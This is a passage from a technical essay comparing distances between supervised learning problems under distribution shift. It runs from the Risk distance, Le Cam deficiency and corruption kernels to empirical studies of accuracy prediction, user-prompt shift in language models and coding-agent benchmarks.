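In one example, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the response is always 0. H contains the rules that answer 1 on an interval starting at 0, and those that answer 1 on an interval ending at 1. The risk of a rule is the length of its interval. If the distance between two rules is the average difference in their losses, the rules form a circle. An interval starting at 0 can grow until it covers all the inputs, and from there an interval ending at 1 can shrink to nothing. The risk has one minimum on this circle, at the empty interval, where the rule always answers 0.

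Removing the rules whose interval starts at 0 and has a length between 0 and t cuts the circle open. A learner that shrinks an interval starting at 0 then gets stuck at length t, with a risk of t, although always-0 is still in the class. The Risk distance between the two problems is at most t, because we can match every missing rule with always-0.

The Connected Risk distance does not permit this matching, because it requires connected sets of predictors to have connected sets of partners. In the cut circle, intervals slightly shorter than t are matched with always-0, while those of length t or more are matched with themselves. A small connected set of rules around length t therefore has partners at opposite ends of the new class.

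This adds stability for the shape of the risk landscape, which is the risk viewed as a height above each predictor. Mémoli and colleagues summarise the landscape by its Reeb graph, which merges predictors into one point if they have the same risk and belong to the same connected piece at that height. Each local minimum becomes a branch that points down, and the height of the lowest point is the constrained Bayes risk. The distance between two Reeb graphs is the smallest height difference possible between two functions on a common space that have those Reeb graphs. This distance is at least the difference between the constrained Bayes risks and at most the Connected Risk distance.

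But the Connected Risk distance between the virus problems is still zero. The two constants have different losses on every case, so they are isolated points, and exchanging them breaks no connection. Both Reeb graphs consist of one point at height 0.25 and one at 0.75, with no record of which constant is at 0.25. The distance has the same weakness for richer classes, because a strong isomorphism preserves the average difference in loss between any two predictors and so preserves every connection.

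### Putting weights on the predictors

The weighted distance, which averages over predictors according to given weights, can detect the exchange if the two constant predictors have unequal weights. Take p = 1 and give each constant the same weight in both problems. Let c be the probability that the coupling of cases matches a patient with a record of the other type, carrier with non-carrier or the reverse. Let t be the weight that the coupling of predictors puts on matching always-0 with always-1. Because each constant has the same weight in both problems, the coupling must also put weight t on matching always-1 with always-0.

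A constant matched with itself has an average gap of c, and one matched with the other constant has an average gap of 1 − c. The distance is therefore the smallest value of

(1 − 2t)c + 2t(1 − c) = (1 − 4t)c + 2t.

Here c can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and t anywhere between 0 and the smaller of the two weights.

- **Equal weights.** We can take t = 0.5 and c = 1, which exchanges everything, and the distance is 0.
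- **Weights of 0.9 and 0.1.** Now t is at most 0.1, so 1 − 4t is positive and the best c is 0.5. The expression becomes 0.5(1 − 4t) + 2t = 0.5 whatever t is, so the distance is 0.5.

The distance stays at 0.5 until the smaller weight exceeds 0.25, then falls linearly to 0 as the weights become equal. It is 0.4 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.02 with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. As p goes to infinity, the distance depends on the worst matched pair that has any weight, so any unequal weights give 0.5.

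The weights work here because they are assigned to specific predictors. An analyst who considers always-1 far more plausible than always-0, both in the population and on file, effectively rules out the exchange. But a small weighted distance still guarantees little about predictors with little weight. D is an upper bound on the weighted distance for every p, and unlike the weighted distance, it limits the change in every predictor's risk.

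### The case for ignoring names

The zero distance would be useful to someone who knew how to translate between the two virus problems. If the clinic swapped the labels in its file before training, 75% of the records would show carriers, the learner would pick always-1, and its target risk would be 0.25. Mémoli and colleagues suggest that an optimal coupling and correspondence might serve as "a kind of dictionary" between two problems. The clinic has no such dictionary, since finding one requires knowing the target law. If only 25% of its patients were carriers, the original file would be representative, and swapping the labels would make it misleading.

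When the aim is to compare tasks rather than move a predictor between them, it makes sense for the distance not to depend on names. Two hospitals have the same problem even if one codes a benign tumour as 0 and the other as 1. When two tasks have different responses, such as graduation and illness, they have no predictor in common, so there is no diagonal matching and D is undefined. Mémoli and colleagues want a map of the whole space of problems, on which a classification problem with severe label noise might lie near a regression problem with biased sampling. A method for the second could then be translated to help with the first. Comparing problems this way requires freedom in how predictors are matched, but that freedom makes the Risk distance unsafe as a test of whether a trained model will still work.

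### Le Cam's deficiency

Le Cam's theory of statistical experiments applies to supervised learning if we treat the response y as the unknown and the input x as the data. The experiment is then the distribution of x given y. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2014) review the theory in *Le Cam meets LeCun* to study which features of the data are useful for every task.

For two experiments T and U with the same unknowns, the directed deficiency δ(T, U) measures how well data from T can be used to imitate data from U. The imitation procedure may be random, but it must be the same whatever the unknown is. The deficiency is the smallest worst-case error that any such procedure can achieve, with error measured here by total variation and the worst case taken over values of the unknown.

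The error in imitating one problem from the other can differ a good deal between the two directions. Under the original age-based recording, an ill patient is younger with probability 0.18 in the population and 0.47 in the file. For a well patient, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.97. Reporting 40% of the population's older patients as younger imitates the file's ages with an error of 0.04 for both diagnoses. The best imitation in the other direction reports about a quarter of younger patients as older and has an error of 0.17. Le Cam's distance is the larger of the two errors, which makes it symmetric.

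These numbers limit how much the expected loss of the best decision rules can differ. For any loss between 0 and 1 and any disease rate, the best rule that uses ages distributed as in the population is at most 0.04 worse than the best rule that uses ages distributed as on file. In the other direction the limit is 0.17. Van Rooyen and Williamson also prove that, for a fixed distribution of the unknown, the symmetric deficiency equals the largest difference in lowest risk that any loss of a given size can produce.

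The virus problems are at distance zero here too, but for another reason. Le Cam's theory keeps the unknowns fixed, so carriers cannot be swapped with non-carriers. But it does not include how common each response is, which is all that changed. The deficiency is therefore zero in every case of label shift, however badly the bias distorts the choice of predictor.

If the deficiency is small, a decision rule transfers from U to T with an increase in risk of at most the deficiency, for losses between 0 and 1. This requires the user to process each new input with the imitation procedure first, and each response to be equally common in both settings. A clinic that uses its learned rule unchanged in general meets neither condition.

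### Corruption as a random map

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, describe corrupted data by the process that corrupts them. A Markov kernel T turns each clean case into a random corrupted one, with probabilities that depend only on that case. Suppose the clinic records everybody but its test misses two thirds of the carriers. The file then shows 0.75 × 1/3 = 25% carriers, the same as under selection.

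If a linear map can undo the kernel, a learner can correct the loss so that its average over the corrupted data equals the clean risk. With the faulty test, a case recorded as a carrier gets three times the loss for a carrier minus twice the loss for a non-carrier, and a case recorded as a non-carrier keeps its ordinary loss. The corrected risk is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for always-0 and 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 for always-1, the same as in the population. The method in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) requires the corruption to be fixed, known and reconstructible.

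Correcting the loss makes the estimated risks noisier. Their errors grow with the largest corrected loss, which is 3 instead of 1, so the guarantee requires nine times as many records. The paper's lower bound for the same kernel implies only three times as many, and the true requirement may lie anywhere between. The paper also gives a rule for buying data of several qualities, which is to start with the kind that has the lowest price per record multiplied by the square of its largest corrected loss. Records from the faulty test would be worth buying if they cost less than a ninth as much as clean ones.

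The best achievable worst-case risk can never be lower with corrupted data than with clean data, but that alone is not enough to rank two different corruptions.

Selection fits the framework badly, because the chance that a given record is in the file depends on who else is in the population. Under the clinic's rule, a population of only carriers produces a file of only carriers, and a population with no carriers produces a file with none. A Markov kernel treats each case separately, so it would have to turn an even mixture of these populations into an even mixture of the two files, with 50% carriers. Selection produces a file with 10% carriers, so no single kernel can reproduce the selection rule for every target.

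Selection does become a kernel if the clinic keeps a blank entry for every patient it fails to record. Each case then either stays as it is or turns blank, with fixed probabilities. The corrected loss multiplies the loss on a recorded case by 1/s and gives blanks a loss of zero. The weight 1/s is right here because the average includes the blanks, whereas it was wrong for an average over the file alone. For the always-0 predictor, the average corrected loss is 0.075 × 10 = 0.75.

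In *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (2023), Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson classify kernels by which of the input and response they depend on and which they change. They classify selection bias, defined by a bounded density, as non-Markovian in its original form. They also prove that for any two fixed distributions some kernel turns one into the other, because each coupling of the two defines such a kernel.

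Their framework connects to the Risk distance because the couplings in the virus example correspond to faulty tests. The coupling that gave a distance of zero corresponds to a test that is wrong about every patient, and the one that gave D = 0.5 corresponds to a test that misses two thirds of the carriers. Both tests would turn a population with 75% carriers into a file with 25%, but neither matches what the clinic did.

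| Approach | What it compares | Symmetric? | How it represents selection | Virus problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk distance | whole problems, with free matching of predictors | yes | a change of law | 0 |
| diagonal distortion | the same predictors under two laws | yes | a change of law | 0.5 |
| Le Cam's deficiency | how informative the inputs are about the response | only after taking the larger direction | a change in the inputs given the response, if any | 0 |
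| corruption kernels | clean data with damaged data | no | a kernel for one given pair of laws, or a kernel with blanks | no distance defined |

Iacovissi and colleagues aim to classify corruptions and leave measuring them to later work. In their main results, they rewrite a corrupted problem as a clean one with a different loss and, if the kernel changes the inputs, a different predictor class. For the test that misses two thirds of the carriers, only the loss changes. Training on the file is equivalent to training on the clinic's actual patients with a loss of 1/3 for treating a carrier as a non-carrier and 2/3 for treating a carrier correctly, so always-0 is the better policy under that loss.

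## Do measured distances predict how models perform on real data?

Total variation, the discrepancy and the Risk distance bound how much a model's risk can change when the distribution changes. An analyst would usually prefer a distance she can measure beforehand and use to predict how much worse the model will do. A distance can be useful for this only if it measures the part of the distribution that has changed, so we start with methods for identifying that part.

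### Splitting a drop into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance between a change in the inputs and a change in the response given the inputs. We can only compare how the response behaves at inputs that occur in both samples. They therefore construct a shared input distribution with density proportional to

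p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the training and target densities of the inputs. Most of its probability falls on inputs that are common in both. The drop is then the sum of three changes in risk:

1. Replace the training inputs with the shared inputs, keeping the training response.
2. Replace the training response with the target response, keeping the shared inputs.
3. Replace the shared inputs with the target inputs, keeping the target response.

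Younger patients make up 68% of the shared distribution for the clinic's age-based file, compared with 80% of the file and 50% of the population. The risk of always-0 rises from 0.34 to 0.42 in step 1, does not change in step 2 and reaches 0.55 in step 3. The whole rise counts as a change in inputs, which is correct.

The answer is less clear for the file that lacks many ill older patients because they stay at home. There the risk of always-0 is 0.22, which is 0.33 too low. Steps 1 and 3 add up to 0.18 and step 2 is 0.15, so the inputs seem to account for 55% of the gap. But weighting the file by age raises the measured risk only to 0.27, which closes 0.05 of the gap. The figures differ because step 3 adds older patients at their true disease rate of 0.9, not at the rate on file. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) instead changes all the inputs first and the response second,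 which attributes 0.05 of the gap (14%) to the inputs and 0.28 to the response. A percentage "due to covariate shift" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the order of the steps.

Cai and colleagues estimate the three steps with relative weights from a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from target inputs. The method needs responses from the target, but only enough to evaluate a model, not to train one.

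Cai and colleagues tested the decomposition on US census records by predicting whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states, and much of the drop fell in step 2. Adding education back raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the drop on the general population fell mostly in step 3. New data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, step 1 was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Because the researchers built these shifts themselves, the tests are good evidence that the method works, but they don't show how common each kind of shift is.

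They also used it to examine why training a network to make old and new data look alike fails on satellite images. This training reduced the part of the drop that came from the features, but the part that came from the response given the features grew, and the network did no better on the new images than an ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues had described this failure in theory.

### How often is covariate shift enough?

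Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the same decomposition to census and traffic data. They studied 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, the change in the response given the inputs accounted for more than half of the drop (they give 80% in the introduction). The table shows eight of their cases. The last column, R², measures how well a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one across 22 learning methods, each with many settings. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

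| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from the response given the inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| public health cover, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
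| road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| public health cover, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Only the last row is close to pure covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues had to create it. They drew 80% of the training data and 20% of the target data from people aged about 25 or under, all within California. Among the natural shifts they studied, changes in the inputs were prominent only when the data came from different years.

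They attribute this to tables leaving out variables that matter. Wages for the same job and education differ between California and Puerto Rico for reasons that the census form does not record. When they added a variable for how well a person speaks English, the drop in performance between the two places fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. They expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where people usually label the input by looking at it.

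So for tables like these, covariate shift is rarely an adequate model of a large drop in accuracy. The count is weaker evidence about small drops, because it leaves out every pair whose accuracy fell by 8 points or less. Most of the shifts were also between places, whereas a clinic that records patients by age alone has a shift within one population, like the simulated shift.

Some evidence suggests that a change in inputs can still be a useful warning. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) used data from the Pipeline project and ManyLabs1, in which research teams at many sites repeated the same experiments. With suitably standardised measures, the change in the participants' characteristics was an upper bound on the change in the outcome given those characteristics, which usually can't be observed. The two changes also tended to increase together. This pattern was found in those experiments and is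 not a theorem. The clinic's example of pure concept shift is an exception, because the file there has exactly the right mix of ages but the wrong disease rate.

### A distance between datasets

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed a distance that covers inputs and labels together and requires no trained model. The obstacle is that two datasets may have unrelated labels, such as types of clothing and handwritten digits. They solve it by describing each label through the inputs that carry it:

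1. For every label y, take the distribution α_y of the inputs with that label.
2. Define the distance between two labels as the Wasserstein distance between their distributions.
3. Combine this with the distance between inputs to get a distance between labelled cases, (d(x, x′)^p + W_p(α_y, α_y′)^p)^(1/p).
4. Find the coupling of the two datasets with the smallest average distance.

For the clinic, we set p = 1 and put the two age groups at distance 1. Younger people are 18% of the ill in the population and 47% of the ill on file, so the distance between the two age distributions for the label "ill" is 0.29. For the label "well" it is 0.08. Under the best coupling, the ages contribute 0.30 and the labels contribute 0.30, so the total distance is 0.60.

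The distance is 0.60 whatever the clinic does with the data. With all four predictors the bias does no harm, but with only the two constants it makes the learner pick the worse one. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately made their distance independent of the loss and the predictor class, so it cannot distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one. But it does detect the exchange that the Risk distance does not. In the virus example where x is the result of a perfect test, the Risk distance is zero and this distance is 1, because the inputs determine which label is which.

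In their main experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi took five collections of small images of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing. They trained a network on one collection, retrained its upper layers on another, and compared its error with that of a network trained only on the second collection. Pretraining helped more when the two collections were closer, and the correlation was strong. Surprisingly, the distance placed MNIST, a collection of digits, closer to a collection of letters than to USPS, another collection of digits, and pretraining on the letters did help most on MNIST. Cropping the MNIST digits made them better pretraining data for USPS and most rotations made them worse, which also matched the distance. The correlation held across seven collections of text too, with 100 examples per class in the target, where pretraining on a poorly chosen collection often made performance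 much worse.

These results concern how useful old data are to someone who then trains on labelled data from the target. They do not show how a model will perform if the user leaves it unchanged, as the clinic does. The distance is also symmetric, but training first on B may help with A more than the reverse.

Computing the optimal transport dataset distance exactly takes time of order n⁵ log n in the worst case for datasets of n cases. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore approximate the distribution of inputs under each label with a normal distribution. This gives a lower bound on the exact distance and reduces the time needed to compare the labels to about n²d + d³ for inputs of dimension d. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the calculation further by using one-dimensional projections of the data.

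### Old accuracy as a predictor of new accuracy

Performance before a shift is a much simpler quantity than any distance, and it often predicts performance after the shift better. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on images, and measured each on data like its training data and on shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal distribution function to stretch the ends of the range. For most shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a second test set that other researchers had collected in the same way. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

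The line is usually not the diagonal, so accuracy changes, but by a predictable amount. A bound based on a distance only limits the models to a band around the diagonal and does not predict where in the band a model will fall. Fitting the line, however, requires testing at least a few models on labelled target data.

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions. On slides of breast tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Some artificial kinds of image noise also broke the pattern. Covariate shift doesn't guarantee a linear relationship either. Across the clinic's four predictors, R² between accuracy on file and accuracy in the population is only 0.68 on the ordinary scale, and the two constant predictors swap places in the ranking.

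In the table from Liu and colleagues, R² is 0.75 or more for the two shifts that come mainly from the inputs and at most 0.51 for the other six. R² does not fall steadily as the share of the shift due to the response grows, though, since the taxi data have the largest share and the highest R² of those six. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that prediction can also fail when the training labels are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, because accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data can then become negatively correlated. In that case, a user who picked the model with the best score on the old data would tend to get one of the worst on the new data.

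Where the line does hold, it can help estimate accuracy on new data without new labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other also follows a line, and that its slope is close to that of the accuracy line where old and new accuracy correlate strongly. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can fit the line from unlabelled target data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on shifted data, tested a related method that estimates error directly from disagreement. Its predictions ranked models nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.926 on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. The theory behind the method assumes that the models' confidence matches their accuracy, but the two differed greatly in both cases, and more so for the cells.

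Agreement depends only on the inputs, so it stays the same when the distribution of the response given the inputs changes. An analyst who relies on agreement assumes that no such change has happened.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine large pretrained models for tables. These models read a labelled table as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They used three datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). Average AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 after the shift. Models that did better before the shift generally did better after it, and those pretrained on real tables lost at least as much AUC as those pretrained on artificial ones.

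The study is small, and two of the nine models needed too much computation to run on the largest dataset. It also uses a home loan dataset as its example of label shift, but AUC does not depend on how common each class is, so a pure label shift cannot change it for a fixed model. The drop in AUC on those loans must have come from a change within the classes.

### Language models and the requests people send

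Distances are harder to measure for language models, because the inputs are texts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. They adapted three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each adapted model's answers against those of a reference model trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum compared the results over 192 settings with several measures of shift. One of them, MAUVE, compares how two collections of texts are distributed over a numerical representation of meaning. It is 1 when the collections are alike and near 0 when they have little in common.

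| What differs between training and use | MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the reference | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE predicts how often models lose when the shift is over time, but not across different kinds of shift. The longer the delay between training and use, the further apart the prompts were and the more often the older model lost. Prompts from different user groups were the most alike by MAUVE, yet models lost about as often across user groups as across places, where the prompts had almost nothing in common.

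The study's design may explain part of this. For time, the reference model trained on all months up to the test month, including months the older model had also seen, while for user groups and places it trained only on the group or place in question. Heavy users also tend to reuse templates, so the reference model may have seen near copies of the test prompts. The average loss rate of 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance, is the share of comparisons lost to a model with better-matched training data. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the decided comparisons, and over time the older model lost only 54% of them.

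In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured how the way a request is written affects coding agents, which are language models that edit software on their own. Tests of these agents usually take their tasks from carefully written bug reports. Of 718 real requests from developers, 88% stated only the problem, with at most some minor context, compared with 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks. The researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks as similarly bare requests in the style of real users and left the underlying software problem unchanged. All seven models they tested then solved fewer tasks, with an average fall of 6.4 percentage points and a range of 4.0 to 8.0.

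The total variation distance between real and benchmark requests is at least 0.88 − 0.07 = 0.81. A bound based on it therefore allows the success rate to change by 81 points or more, about thirteen times the fall that Kim and colleagues measured. Most of the differences between the requests, such as casual wording and missing details of the computing environment, had no significant effect. But when a request to fix a bug no longer stated what the program should do instead, the success rate of the four models in this part of the study fell by 8 points on average. A distance that treats all these differences alike cannot be used to predict which ones will lower the success rate.

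The ranking also changed slightly, with one model moving from fourth to second place and overtaking another by half a point. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between these two shifted by 3.7 points, but their published success rates give a shift of 1.5. They did not test the strongest models of the time, and every agent worked from a single request with no chance to ask questions.

A benchmark's questions can also be harder or easier than the questions models get in use. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks from the results of many language models, and put each benchmark's difficulties on a scale from 0 to 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between these difficulties and a target distribution. The bound K × W₁ applies here too. If the gap in performance between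 two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target distribution by at most L times the distance.

For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the distance is 0.164. With an L of 0.5, the bound is 0.08, so a model that leads by more than 8 points under the target distribution would also lead on the benchmark. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at a distance of 0.10 or more. The target was an even spread over all difficulties. Sun and colleagues prove that this is the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about where two models differ, but they had no data on how hard actual users' questions are. Their distances measure how unevenly a benchmark covers the range of difficulty, and a benchmark with a large distance might still suit a user whose questions are mostly easy.

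### Has anyone measured the Risk distance?

Mémoli and colleagues meant the Risk distance for proofs, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have estimated it on real data. Published results can still give a lower limit. Under the 0-1 loss, the Risk distance is at least the largest gap between a risk in one problem and the nearest risk in the other. For example, suppose H contains only the seven models that Kim and colleagues tested on coding tasks, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. The best model fails on 46.1% of the original requests, while every model fails on at least 54.1% of the realistic ones. The two problems are therefore at least 0.08 apart, ignoring sampling error.

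An upper limit on the Risk distance requires each model's results on each task. If we match every task with its rewritten version and every model with itself, the diagonal distortion, and therefore the Risk distance, is at most the largest share of tasks on which any one model's outcome changes. This limit would be somewhat too high, because agents sometimes succeed on one attempt and fail on the next at the same request. It would also hold only for these seven models, and adding another to H could raise it.
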